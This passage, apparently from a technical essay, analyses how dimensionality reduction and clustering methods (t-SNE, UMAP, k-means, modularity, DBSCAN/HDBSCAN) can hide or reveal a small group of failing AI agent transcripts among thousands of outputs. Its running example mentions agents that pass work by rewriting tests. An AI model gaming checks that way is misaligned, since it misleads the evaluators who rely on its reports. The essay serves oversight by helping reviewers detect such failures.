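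Other data seem to produce the opposite problem. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) plotted the internal states of GPT-2 and LLaMa, with one vector for each token at each layer. They warn that a few extremely long vectors can obscure the structure among the rest, in UMAP plots as well as PCA plots. In their data, these vectors belonged to the first token of each text. With 64 texts for LLaMa, there were at least 64 such vectors, perhaps enough to act as a compact group instead of isolated points. One remedy they describe is to scale all vectors to the same length. Many text embeddings already have length 1, so this problem should be rare in plots of outputs.

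### Different distances, same plot

A compact group of failures can avoid the fate of an isolated one and appear as an island. But its separation from the majority on the plot does not show how distinct it is in full dimension. One reason is that t-SNE gives the same result if we add a constant *C* to all the squared distances in the data. Each numerator in the affinity formula then becomes

exp(−(*d*ᵢⱼ² + *C*) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) · exp(−*C* / 2σᵢ²)

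The last factor is the same for every *j* and appears in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the affinities do not change. The σᵢ that produces the chosen perplexity does not change either. Lee and Verleysen (2011) showed in *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants* that this holds even if *C* differs from one output to another. Multiplying all distances by a constant also leaves the affinities unchanged, because σᵢ scales in proportion.

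We can always add such a constant by giving each output an extra dimension of its own, in which it has the value √(*C*/2) and all other outputs have 0. Any two outputs then differ in two of the new dimensions, and each adds *C*/2 to their squared distance. For text embeddings, the extra dimensions would correspond to details unique to each output.

In the earlier example, outputs in the same group were 0.8 apart and a failure and an ordinary output were 1.41 times as far apart. The squared distances are 0.64 and 1.28. Subtracting 0.6 from both, or adding 10, gives two other datasets with exactly the same t-SNE affinities:

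| Change to squared distances | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Ratio | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 4.12 | 0.76 |
| none | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.41 | 0.29 |
| +10 | 3.26 | 3.36 | 1.03 | 0.03 |

*An illustration with equal distances within and between groups.*

The failures are extremely distinct in the first dataset, but in the last they are almost as far from one another as from the other points. A reviewer with only the t-SNE plot cannot tell which of the three datasets it came from.

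Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset divided into clusters, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset with the same stationary t-SNE plots at every perplexity but only that fraction of the original's silhouette score. They prove similar results for two other measures of cluster separation. A plot with perfectly tight clusters can therefore come from data with hardly any separation.

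To show this on real data, they took measurements of 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions and built an impostor dataset. They computed the table of squared distances between cells, shrank every entry, added 1 to each entry for two different cells, and calculated coordinates that fit the new table. The t-SNE plots of the real cells and the impostor were practically indistinguishable. In a picture of the distance tables, however, the clusters stood out for the real cells and nearly disappeared for the impostor. The distances had the same order in both tables, so every cell also had the same nearest neighbours in the same order. The impostor's plot is therefore accurate about which cells are nearest to each other, and misleading only about how much nearer they are than other cells.

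Many teams reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE, and this step breaks the exact invariance. But in tests with 1,000 artificial points, Bergam and colleagues still found series of datasets that differed greatly in separation but produced similar plots.

UMAP also gave the real cells and the impostor similar plots, although the clusters moved to different positions. UMAP's formula subtracts ρᵢ from plain distances instead of squared ones, so adding a constant to all the plain distances doesn't change its affinities. When all distances are nearly equal, as in the impostor, adding a constant to the squared distances is almost the same as adding one to the plain distances. That may be why UMAP's plots were similar but not identical.

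Because of the invariance, the plot can also depend on very small differences. Bergam and colleagues prove that any plot t-SNE can produce can also come from data in which all distances are equal to within an arbitrarily small margin. They started with 200 equally distant points, systematically changed the squared distances by at most about 1% in several ways, and got very different plots. UMAP was similarly unstable on the same datasets. These changes were designed to produce particular plots, and random changes of the same size would be far less likely to create clear clusters.

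### Remote groups of failures

Adding a constant changes all distances at once, but an evaluator usually wants to know how remote one particular group is, and the plot shows little about that either. Suppose the 50 failures keep their distances from one another but move from 1.41 times to ten times as far from the majority. Their island would look much the same. In UMAP with n_neighbors at 15, a failure's listed neighbours are all other failures in both cases, so the distance to the majority doesn't affect the failures' affinities. In t-SNE, the failures have almost no affinity for ordinary outputs even at the shorter distance, and moving them away can only bring it closer to zero.

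A plot can therefore show a group of failures clearly without showing how far it is from other groups. A reviewer who wants to read the strangest groups first has to rank them by their distances in the original embeddings, but can still use the plot to choose which groups to compare.

### Filtering out noise

The property that hides distances also helps t-SNE find groups. Lee and Verleysen argue that it largely explains why t-SNE and related methods outperform older methods that try to preserve distances.

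Their argument starts from how distances behave in high dimensions. If data is bell-shaped with the same spread in each of *M* dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distances between points is √(2/*M*) times their average. That is 100% of the average in two dimensions but only 2.6% in 3,072. The distances in the data therefore share a large common part, which a flat plot cannot reproduce. t-SNE can ignore this part and work with the remaining differences.

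The earlier example of failures that differ from the majority along a single axis shows how much this helps. With a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance between two ordinary outputs averages 6,144 and typically varies by about 157. If the failures lie 30 standard deviations out along their axis, their squared distances to ordinary outputs average 900 more. The unsquared distances, 78.4 and 83.9, differ by only 7%. But 900 is more than five times the random variation in squared distance, so the failures' nearest neighbours are almost all other failures, and t-SNE can draw them as a group.

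The filter removes only the part that all distances share. It cannot help with failures only 10 standard deviations out, because that distance adds 100 to the squared distances, which is less than the random variation of 157.

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. They plotted two bell-shaped clusters in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, yet t-SNE kept showing two clusters. The clusters were real, so a method that accurately showed how similar the distances were would have been less useful for finding them. For an evaluator searching for unknown failures, the invariance is probably an advantage on balance, as long as nobody reads the gap around an island as a measure of how different its outputs are.

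Near-duplicates make t-SNE less able to ignore the part that an output's squared distances have in common. Lee and Verleysen point out that this part can be no larger than the output's smallest squared distance, because a squared distance cannot be negative. If an agent produced two almost identical transcripts, the smallest distance for each is close to zero. The near-duplicate then dominates the transcript's affinities, much as the inserted point did in the previous section, and blurs the differences among all the other neighbours. Lee and Verleysen propose raising every distance below a threshold, such as the distance to an output's tenth nearest neighbour, to that threshold. A team using standard t-SNE can get much of the same benefit by counting and then removing near-duplicate transcripts before plotting. The count matters because an agent that repeats the same failure many times will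 also produce near-duplicates.

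## Clustering in full dimension

A team can avoid the distortions of a plot by clustering the outputs on all 3,072 numbers before drawing it. The clustering algorithm does not use plot coordinates, so errors in the projection cannot affect the clusters. The team can then list the clusters by size, read a few outputs from each, and measure the original distances between them.

Suppose the algorithm returns 40 clusters and the team reads five outputs from each, 200 in total. If the ten failures have a cluster to themselves, the team will read five of them. If the team picked 200 outputs at random, it would have about a one in three chance of reading any of the failures. This advantage disappears if the algorithm merges the failures with ordinary outputs or discards them, and every common type of algorithm can do one or the other.

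### Distance concentration

The usual objection to clustering in full dimension is that distances between points become nearly equal when there are many dimensions, an effect called distance concentration. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999) that if the spread of the distances shrinks relative to their average as dimensions are added, the farthest point ends up barely farther away than the nearest. In a simulation with a million evenly scattered points, the farthest was roughly ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

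In the earlier example, 50 failures are displaced by 10 standard deviations along one axis. With 1,000 dimensions, squared distances average 2,000 within a group and 2,100 between groups, so typical distances are 44.7 and 45.8. Individual distances vary around these values with a standard deviation of about 1, so the gap is only about one standard deviation. Extra dimensions of noise raise both typical distances and narrow the gap between them, but the spread stays the same, as derived in *Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025).

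A gap of one standard deviation might be enough to separate the groups if they were the same size, but ordinary outputs outnumber the failures by 99 to 1. Around 500 ordinary outputs are closer to a given failure than a typical other failure is, and only about two of its ten nearest neighbours are failures. An algorithm that joins nearby outputs is therefore unlikely to isolate the failures.

The standard reply is that the theorem's condition fails when the data has well-separated clusters. Beyer and colleagues themselves note that a point in a tight cluster remains much closer to the cluster's other members than to anything else. In the earlier example, failures were 0.8 from one another and 1.13 from ordinary outputs, so concentration is not an obstacle, however many dimensions the embeddings have.

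The number of dimensions matters less than how many of them help to separate the groups. Houle, Kriegel and colleagues tested this in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2010), using 10,000 artificial points in 100 clusters. The clusters were easy to separate when all 640 dimensions carried information about them. When only ten did, ranking points by distance was barely better than chance at putting members of the same cluster first, scoring below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

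Extra dimensions can even help. Herrmann and colleagues ran DBSCAN on three clusters whose centres differed by 0.5 in every dimension. In 100 dimensions, even the best setting gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.003, no better than a random grouping. In 1,000 dimensions, DBSCAN found the clusters more easily, though not perfectly. This is because, by the calculation above, the gap between typical distances within and across neighbouring clusters grows from 0.9 standard deviations in 100 dimensions to 2.7 in 1,000. Powell (2022), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, found that k-means recovered five well-separated clusters in every test from 5 to 350 dimensions.

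An evaluator therefore needs to know which case applies. According to *The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* (2021), the objection does not hold if a histogram of all the distances has more than one peak. This is a poor check for a rare group, because only 2% of all pairs join one of the 50 failures to an ordinary output, or 0.4% if there are ten failures. The histogram could have several peaks because of the codebases, or one peak despite a distinct group of failures. The neighbour test on known failures, described earlier, is more informative.

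Houle and colleagues also suggest a remedy for weak contrast. A ranking of neighbours can stay useful when the distances themselves are nearly equal, so they measure the similarity of two points by how many entries their neighbour lists share. This improved the rankings considerably when the original distances already separated the clusters to some degree. It worked well when the lists had about as many entries as the clusters had points. The right length is therefore hard to choose for a group of unknown size. For one of ten failures, a list of 100 would contain at least 91 ordinary outputs.

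### K-means and the uniform effect

K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size even when the real groups are very unequal, which is now known as the uniform effect. Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, measured this effect by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. In their experiments, the coefficient usually fell between 0.3 and 1.0. Results for a related method in *Small Is Not Dead* (2026) correspond to values between about 0.4 and 1.1.

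The effect follows from what k-means minimises, the total squared distance from outputs to their cluster centres. He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, explains it for two clusters with *N*₁ and *N*₂ members and centres a distance *D* apart. Minimising the total is then equivalent to maximising *N*₁*N*₂*D*², and for a given *D* the product is largest when the clusters are equal. Using two centres instead of one reduces the total by

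*N*₁*N*₂*D*² / (*N*₁ + *N*₂)

In the running example, the squared distance between two outputs averages 0.64 within a group and 1.28 across groups. The squared distance between the two group centres is the difference, 0.64, and each output's squared distance from its own centre averages half the within-group average, or 0.32. Giving the 50 failures their own centre therefore reduces the total squared distance from outputs to their centres by 50 × 4,950 / 5,000 × 0.64 = 31.7.

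The alternative is to leave the failures with the majority and cut the majority in half. If ordinary outputs follow a bell curve along their widest direction, a cut through the middle removes 64% of the variance along it. The saving depends on how much of the majority's variance that direction holds:

| Use of the second centre | Squared error saved |
|---|---|
| Separate the 50 failures | 31.7 |
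| Separate a group of 10 failures | 6.4 |
| Halve the majority, widest direction holding 3% of its variance | 30 |
| Halve the majority, widest direction holding 10% | 101 |

*An illustration for the running example, not a measurement.*

K-means gives the 50 failures the second centre only if the direction of greatest variance accounts for less than about 3.1% of the majority's variance. With ten failures, the limit is 0.6%. In the Wikipedia paragraphs mentioned earlier, the first PCA direction accounted for at least 3.3%, which is above both limits. *Clustering* (2018) describes the typical result, in which k-means may split a dense cloud of points and group faraway points with part of it.

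A team looking for rare failures would use more than two centres, which improves the chance of isolating them. Suppose the majority consists of thirty codebases with 165 outputs each, all as far from one another as from the failures. If the team asks for 30 clusters, two of the 31 groups have to share a centre. Merging two codebases adds 52.8 to the error, but merging the failures with a codebase adds only 24.6, so the failures end up sharing a centre with a codebase. If the team asks for 31 or more clusters, the best solution gives the failures their own centre. Any further centres would be used to split codebases. Splitting one reduces the error by only about 3.4, even if its widest direction holds 10% of its variance, which is much less than the 24.6 added by merging the failures with a codebase.

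*Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) recommends the same approach, starting k-means with many more clusters than the data should contain and merging similar ones afterwards. An evaluator can skip the merging and read the extra clusters, which takes some time but avoids merging the failures back into the majority. Despite the uniform effect, k-means can still produce a small cluster among many moderate ones. Thirty clusters of 165 and one of 50, for example, have a coefficient of variation of 0.13, below the typical range. The risk arises when the majority is much larger than the average cluster k-means has to form.

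But k-means doesn't always reach the best solution, because the result depends on where the centres start. If the algorithm picks 40 outputs at random as starting centres, the chance that at least one is a failure is 33% for the group of 50 and 8% for the group of ten. When no centre starts in the group, k-means assigns the failures to the nearest ordinary centre, and they may stay there. Repeating the run helps, but software usually keeps the run with the lowest total error, which may have divided the codebases better and still missed the failures.

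A team can catch many of these cases by sorting the outputs in each cluster by their distance from the centre. If the 50 failures share a centre with one codebase, they are typically 0.83 from it, while the ordinary outputs are typically 0.60 from it. A single failure displaced by the same amount would be about 0.98 from the centre, so sorting can also reveal isolated outputs, which k-means would rarely put in their own cluster.

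He instead proposes changing the algorithm to equilibrium k-means, in which the points around one centre repel the other centres. Large clusters repel more strongly, which keeps the centres from crowding into them. In tests on 20 datasets, the method performed much better than ordinary k-means on unbalanced data and about as well on balanced data. It still needs the number of clusters in advance.

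### Graph communities and the resolution limit

Graph-based clustering avoids centres and divides a network of neighbouring outputs into densely linked groups, called communities. A common way to choose among possible divisions is to maximise modularity,

*Q* = Σ [ *l*ₛ/*L* − (*d*ₛ/2*L*)² ]

where *L* is the number of links in the whole graph, *l*ₛ the number inside community *s*, and *d*ₛ the number of link ends attached to its members. The first term is the share of links inside the community. The second is the share expected if the links were random but every output kept its number of links.

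Fortunato and Barthélemy proved in *Resolution limit in community detection* that maximizing this measure can merge small communities even when they are perfectly distinct. Merging communities 1 and 2 raises *Q* whenever the number of links between them exceeds *d*₁*d*₂/2*L*. Since *L* counts every link in the graph, adding unrelated outputs lowers this threshold. If two equal communities each have fewer than about √(*L*/2) internal links, a single link between them can be enough for merging them to raise *Q*.

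A ring of 30 groups of five points illustrates the limit. All the points in a group are linked to one another, and one link joins each group to the next. Anyone looking at the graph would see 30 communities, and this division has a modularity of 0.876. Merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888, so an algorithm that maximises modularity will choose the pairs over the 30 groups.

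Suppose the graph of the 5,000 outputs is built from each output's 15 nearest neighbours and has 50,000 links. If the 50 failures have only one another as neighbours, and no ordinary output has a failure as a neighbour, no link connects the failures to the rest. Merging them with another group would then not increase modularity.

The group of ten is more likely to be merged into a larger community. Each failure can list only nine others from the group as neighbours, so its other six neighbours must be ordinary outputs. The group has 45 internal links, 60 outgoing links and 150 link ends, while a codebase of 165 outputs has about 3,300 link ends. The threshold for merging the two is 150 × 3,300 / 100,000, or just under five links between them. If the 60 outgoing links are spread evenly over thirty codebases, each codebase receives two, and the ten failures remain a separate community. But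 ten similar failures probably have similar neighbours, and merging raises the modularity once five of their links go to the same codebase.

Two unrelated groups of ten failures merge even more easily. Their threshold is 150 × 150 / 100,000 = 0.2, so one link is enough. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) warns that a few false links can join small, unrelated groups. Anyone who reads a community of 20 failures will notice both kinds, so for an evaluator this error is milder than having ten failures inside a community of 175, where they are much easier to miss.

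Most software has a resolution setting that multiplies the threshold. At a resolution of 4, merging the ten failures with a codebase would take about 20 links instead of five, but large groups would also break into more pieces. Other methods replace modularity. One of them, the Constant Potts Model, meets a formal definition of being free of the resolution limit. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) points out that this definition is weak, because an algorithm that returned the whole ring of 30 groups as one community would also satisfy it. Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend examining the structure inside every community found by maximising modularity. A team can do this by running the algorithm again on each community. The threshold then depends only on the links in that community, so a small group has a better chance of separating.

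### Minimum cluster size and noise labels

Density-based methods do not need the number of clusters in advance and do not favour clusters of equal size. DBSCAN has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. An output is a core point if at least the minimum number of points lie within the radius around it. Core points within the radius of one another belong to the same cluster, and any other output within the radius of a core point joins that point's cluster. DBSCAN labels the remaining outputs as noise.

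A group can therefore be too small for DBSCAN to identify as a cluster. If the minimum is 15 points and ten failures lie far from everything else, none of them can be a core point, so DBSCAN labels all ten as noise. Lowering the minimum to five would make them a cluster, provided the radius is large enough to link them.

Distance concentration makes the best radius harder to choose as dimensions are added, because a small increase in the radius takes in many more points (*Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect*, 2024). Herrmann and colleagues show how abrupt the effect can be with six objects in two groups of three. At a radius of 0.75, a single pair exactly that far apart joins both groups into one cluster, while at 0.74 the second group all becomes noise. A few honest repairs that resemble rewritten tests could join the failures to the majority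 in the same way.

HDBSCAN raises the required density step by step, instead of using a fixed radius, and records how the data splits. A part that splits off counts as a new cluster only if it has at least the minimum cluster size. If the minimum is 15, a distant group of ten splits off early, while the codebases are still connected, and usually ends up as noise. If the ten lie close to one codebase, they may split off only after that codebase has become a cluster, and HDBSCAN may then assign them to that cluster. Their membership strength, a score reported for each output, will be low, so the team should also read the lowest-scoring outputs in each cluster.

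HDBSCAN can label most of the data as noise. UMAP's guide *Using UMAP for Clustering* applies it to 70,000 handwritten digits after reducing them to 50 dimensions with PCA. With a minimum cluster size of 500, HDBSCAN assigned only 17% of the digits to clusters and labeled the other 83% as noise. The cluster assignments were almost all correct, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.998. The guide attributes the noise to the number of dimensions, since points in a high-dimensional space are too sparse to form dense regions unless there are very many of them.

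A team that reads only the clusters would miss every failure in the noise, including any isolated failure and any group below the minimum size. If the noise list has 250 outputs, the team can read all of it. If it has 83% of the 5,000 outputs, reading 100 random outputs from the list gives a 22% chance of finding at least one of the ten failures, barely better than the 18% chance from reading 100 random outputs from the full set.

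Sorting a long noise list by distance to the nearest neighbour puts isolated outputs at the top, but it leaves the group of ten near the bottom because its members are close to one another. To find such groups, the team can run HDBSCAN again on the noise alone, with a minimum cluster size of about five. Some of these clusters will be accidental, but reading two or three outputs from each is much quicker than reading thousands.

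### Clustering first and projecting afterwards

A team that has found clusters in full dimension may still want a plot of them. It can colour an ordinary t-SNE or UMAP plot by cluster, or use the clusters to build the plot. Coda and colleagues take the second approach with Cluster+Embed, the method from the earlier example of ten clusters in a ring. It has three steps:

1. Cluster the data with any suitable algorithm.
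2. Project each cluster to two dimensions separately, for instance with PCA or with TriMap, a method based on comparisons among three points at a time.
3. Arrange the projected clusters on the page by moving, rotating or reflecting each as a whole, so that distances between points in different clusters match the original distances as closely as possible.

The third step leaves the distances inside each cluster's projection unchanged. Multiplying all the target distances between clusters by the same factor, as in the ring example, roughly preserves their proportions. Readers then know how the plot exaggerates the gaps, whereas t-SNE stretches distances by different amounts across the plot.

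Coda and colleagues compared the method with t-SNE and UMAP using neighbour recall over 30 neighbours and the rank correlation between group distances in the data and in the plot. A correlation of 1 means the plot puts all pairs of groups in the right order, from nearest to farthest.

| Data | Recall: Cluster+Embed | Recall: t-SNE | Recall: UMAP | Correlation: Cluster+Embed | Correlation: t-SNE | Correlation: UMAP |
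|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain cells | 58% | 60% | 58% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Handwritten digits | 38% | 41% | 40% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Cells from human brain organoids | 43% | 51% | 47% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

*Cluster+Embed with TriMap in the second step. For the digits and organoids, the correlation uses distances along a graph of neighbours.*

Cluster+Embed represented the distances between groups better in all three datasets, but its neighbour recall was lower. It is therefore a good choice for judging how far a known cluster is from the others, which t-SNE and UMAP plots show badly. Like the averages discussed earlier, these scores are weak evidence about a group that makes up 1% of the data.

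The plot also depends on the first clustering. In a test on the digits, with a different projection method, Coda and colleagues varied the number of clusters. Ten clusters gave a correlation of 0.73, but four gave 0.46 and sixteen gave 0.49. When the algorithm split a digit into several clusters, the pieces usually landed near one another, though those of the eights did not at 16 and 24 clusters. For the main results, they had adjusted the resolution to get exactly ten clusters, one per digit, but a team looking for unknown failures doesn't know how many clusters to aim for.

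On the mouse data, as on the Target dataset, a clustering can score high overall and still lose groups. Biologists had labelled 133 types of cell, but the first step found only 46 clusters, so at least 87 types had no cluster to themselves. The clustering still had a Rand index of 0.983, where the index is the share of all pairs of points that two groupings both put together or both keep apart. If a clustering of the 5,000 outputs were perfect except that it merged the 50 failures with a codebase of 165 outputs, its Rand index would be 0.999.

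If the first step merges the failures with a codebase, the second step may still reveal them. The displacement of the 50 failures accounts for about 2% of the variance in the full data, which PCA can easily leave out of a plot. Among the 215 outputs in the merged cluster, it accounts for 26%, so PCA will almost certainly show it. For ten failures merged with a codebase, the share rises from 0.4% to about 10%, which may well be enough for PCA to show them. A team therefore has reason to plot each cluster separately, even if it never assembles the plots into a full picture.

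Coda and colleagues mention the option of leaving outputs that the first step labels as noise out of the plot. With a method such as DBSCAN, this could remove both the single failure and the group of ten. A team that wants to see them can add each noise point to its nearest cluster before projecting that cluster, and mark the noise points in a separate colour.

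## Clustering after a reduction to between two and twenty dimensions

The main alternative to clustering on all 3,072 numbers is to reduce the embeddings first, usually with UMAP or PCA, and then cluster the reduced data. This data doesn't have to be plotted, so a team can keep five, ten or twenty dimensions instead of two. The reduction is meant to remove noise and separate clusters so that an algorithm can find them more easily, but any errors it introduces can carry over into the clusters.

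### DBSCAN before and after UMAP

Herrmann and colleagues make the strongest case for reducing dimensions before clustering. They created four datasets, each with three bell-shaped clusters of 500 points, and ran DBSCAN on the original data and on a two-dimensional UMAP projection. Two datasets had clusters of equal density, one in 100 dimensions and the other in 1,000. The other two had clusters of different densities in three dimensions, and one of these also had 1,000 columns of random numbers unrelated to the clusters.

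On the original data, DBSCAN did not recover the clusters perfectly in any of the four datasets, and its best adjusted Rand index in 100 dimensions was 0.003. After UMAP, with n_neighbors set to 5, DBSCAN's results improved on all four and were perfect on three.

The radius also became easier to choose. On the original data, the best radius varied from 0.9 to 42.64 across datasets, and the range that worked could be very narrow. After UMAP, good results began at radii near zero and usually continued over a wide range. This is a practical advantage because Herrmann and colleagues found each best radius by comparing the clusters with the correct ones, which a team looking for unknown failures doesn't have.

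Clustering also improved for real images reduced to three dimensions with UMAP. For 70,000 handwritten digits, the best index rose from 0.00 to 0.90 with n_neighbors at 10, but only to 0.69 at 5. For 70,000 pictures of clothing, it rose from 0.00 to 0.41 against ten categories of clothing, and to 0.75 against five broader ones. UMAP apparently grouped clothes that look alike, and these groups did not always match the original labels.

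UMAP did not help with clusters that overlap heavily. On one such dataset, the best index fell from 0.36 to 0.29.

### How UMAP cuts a bridge between clusters

The previous section's example of six points in two groups of three helps explain the improvement. Two points 0.75 apart linked the groups, and any radius small enough to separate the groups also turned one of them into noise.

Herrmann and colleagues computed UMAP's affinities for these points and used 1 minus the affinity as a distance. They ran DBSCAN on these distances and, separately, on UMAP's layout.

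| Length of neighbour list | Affinity across the bridge | Radii that work on the affinities | Radii that work on the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.83 to 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.01 to 0.42 | 0.70 to 6.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.79 to 20.94 |

*The list includes the point itself. The last column gives average limits over 25 runs.*

With a neighbour list of three, each point has two neighbours besides itself, and its affinities must sum to log₂ 3, or 1.58. For the point at one end of the bridge, the nearest neighbour is in its own group, at a distance of 0.70, and gets the full affinity of 1. The point across the bridge, at 0.75, gets the remaining 0.58. With a list of two, only the nearest neighbour remains and the bridge disappears. The layout step then pushes the unlinked groups apart, which further widens the range of workable radii.

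A short neighbour list could therefore separate rewritten tests from the majority even if a few honest repairs resemble them. But it can also split clusters that belong together. UMAP's clustering guide calls these splits "false tears" and recommends a longer list for clustering than for plotting, such as 30 neighbours instead of the default 15. Splitting a codebase's cluster in two adds a few minutes of reading for an evaluator, while merging ten failures into that cluster may hide them. An evaluator therefore has reason to prefer shorter lists, as long as there are few enough clusters to read.

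### Why results for clusters of 500 do not carry over to rare groups

The experiments with three clusters of 500 do not show whether UMAP would find a group of 10 or 50. In the 100-dimensional dataset, the centres of adjacent clusters are 5 apart and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, so distances within and between clusters overlap too much for any single radius to separate them. But UMAP needs only a few near neighbours for each point, and some of the 499 other points in its cluster will be unusually close. By a rough calculation, more than 80% of a point's five nearest neighbours come from its own cluster, compared with about a third by chance, which is plenty for UMAP to find the clusters.

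Suppose that 50 failures lie at a distance of 5 from a single round majority of 4,950 outputs, as far as the clusters in the experiment were from one another. Because the majority is so much larger, about 13 of a failure's 15 nearest neighbours are ordinary outputs. If there are only ten failures, all 15 usually are. The neighbour lists barely reflect the distance, so UMAP is unlikely to separate the failures from the majority.

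Reducing with UMAP before clustering can therefore strengthen a rare group of failures that already does well on the neighbour test, but it can't create a group when the failures' nearest neighbours are mostly ordinary outputs.

### Fewer points labelled as noise

For groups that pass the neighbour test, reducing first helps mainly because density-based clustering then leaves fewer points unassigned. In the example from UMAP's guide, HDBSCAN left 83% of the handwritten digits unassigned after PCA. With the same settings, it assigned over 99% after UMAP reduced the digits to two dimensions, and the adjusted Rand index over all digits rose from 0.05 to 0.92. K-means on the original 784 dimensions reached 0.37, even with the correct number of clusters.

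The example does not test rare groups. Its minimum cluster size of 500 would correspond to 36 of the 5,000 outputs, so a group of ten would be too small to form a cluster.

The noise list shrank from about 58,000 digits to 585, but some of the digits no longer on it may be outliers that UMAP drew into clusters, so a team should still look for isolated failures in the original embeddings.

### A simulation with mixed results

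Liu and Bar (2026), in *Clustering in High-Dimension*, tested six clustering algorithms on artificial data before and after reducing it to two dimensions. They used three kinds of data, in spaces of up to 256 dimensions: five round clouds, five hollow spheres and two interlocking horseshoes. They reduced the data with either t-SNE or multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to match distances on the plot to the original distances.

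The table shows the median Jaccard index of the best algorithm in each case. To calculate it, take every pair of points that the true grouping, the computed grouping or both put together. The index is the share of these pairs on which the two groupings agree.

| Data | Dimensions | Original data | After MDS | After t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five clouds | 4 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Five clouds | 64 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
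| Five hollow spheres | 4 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Five hollow spheres | 64 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Two horseshoes | 4 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Two horseshoes | 64 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Putting all points in one cluster would score 0.20 on the clouds and spheres and 0.50 on the horseshoes. Without t-SNE, no algorithm scored much above 0.50 on the horseshoes. After t-SNE, single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two clusters with the closest pair of points, typically recovered the horseshoes perfectly. But it scored no better than one big cluster on the 64-dimensional clouds, with or without t-SNE.

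For the clouds and spheres, the choice of algorithm often mattered more than the reduction. On the 64-dimensional clouds, t-SNE raised the score of average linkage, which merges clusters by their average distance, from 0.20 to 0.58, but raised the score of k-means only from 0.47 to 0.53. Liu and Bar conclude that no combination is best for all data, and that an analyst can't know in advance which shapes the data contains.

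The simulation is a limited guide to finding rare failures. The clusters in each dataset were all the same size, and Liu and Bar gave the algorithms the correct number of clusters. They did not test UMAP. They also stopped k-means after one iteration, which probably lowered its scores.

### How many dimensions to keep

De Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering, regression or classification on two-dimensional projections. They would use such projections only to explore data and communicate results. They are cautiously interested in clustering in five to ten dimensions, based on two recent works.

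UMAP's guide is more permissive. It calls clustering on UMAP output "somewhat controversial" and suggests trying different numbers of dimensions, such as ten. It uses two for the digits because that dataset is so easy. It also recommends setting min_dist, which controls how closely points may pack, to zero. Tighter packing makes a plot harder to read but helps an algorithm that looks for dense regions.

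Extra dimensions relieve crowding, and even one can help. Herrmann and colleagues applied UMAP to a two-dimensional dataset of seven tangled clusters. In a two-dimensional projection, two spirals lay closer together than two parts of another cluster did, so no DBSCAN radius could separate the spirals and keep that cluster whole. In a projection with three dimensions, one more than the data had, DBSCAN recovered all seven clusters.

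The number of output dimensions affects only UMAP's layout step, because UMAP computes the affinities beforehand. Reducing to ten dimensions can therefore keep the 50 failures from landing on top of a codebase for lack of room, but it cannot restore neighbours missing from the failures' nearest-neighbour lists.

With PCA, each extra dimension adds new information, but capturing a small group may take many dimensions. PCA to 20 dimensions would lose the group of 50 failures only if 20 other directions together held over 40% of the variance, by the same reasoning as for 50 dimensions. For the group of ten, just over 8% could be enough. PCA to 20 dimensions is therefore fairly safe for the group of 50 but risky for the group of ten.

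### Two separate reductions

A common compromise is to reduce the data twice, once for clustering and once for display. In the GitHub discussion *Does my clustering pipeline make sense?*, a user describes clustering 516,517 pores in 3D-printed material on a two-dimensional UMAP projection. A respondent recommends running UMAP separately for the clustering, with more dimensions, starting at about ten. The user can then colour the two-dimensional plot by the resulting clusters.

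If one island contains two colours, the ten-dimensional version may have separated groups that the flat one merged. The 50 failures might appear as a patch of their own colour inside a codebase's island, where a reviewer who saw only the island's outline would have missed them.

Agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence because both runs start from the same embeddings and, unless the user changes n_neighbors, the same neighbour lists. A group missing from those lists will probably be missing from both results.

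### Hidden subgroups in image classification

Researchers have worked for years on a similar problem in image classifiers, which can be accurate overall but fail on an unlabelled subgroup. Several methods look for these subgroups by clustering. Some succeeded using only one or two dimensions, which is the best evidence against a blanket rule to avoid two-dimensional clustering.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni et al., 2020) presents a method called GEORGE. It takes the activations from a trained classifier's second-to-last layer, reduces them to one or two dimensions and clusters the images within each class. Ordinary clustering often missed small clusters even when they were clearly separate, so GEORGE splits each cluster into five and keeps the pieces that improve the silhouette score and are not too small.

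Sohoni and colleagues report the precision and recall of the cluster that best matched each known subgroup. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that falls in the cluster.

| Subgroup | Share of its class | Dimensions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 8s, with 95% removed | 1.2% | 2, from UMAP | 54% | 74% |
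| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 2, from UMAP | 77% | 92% |
| Water birds photographed on land | 5% | 1, from the classifier's errors | 19% | 91% |
| Blond men | 6% | 1, from the classifier's errors | 14% | 88% |
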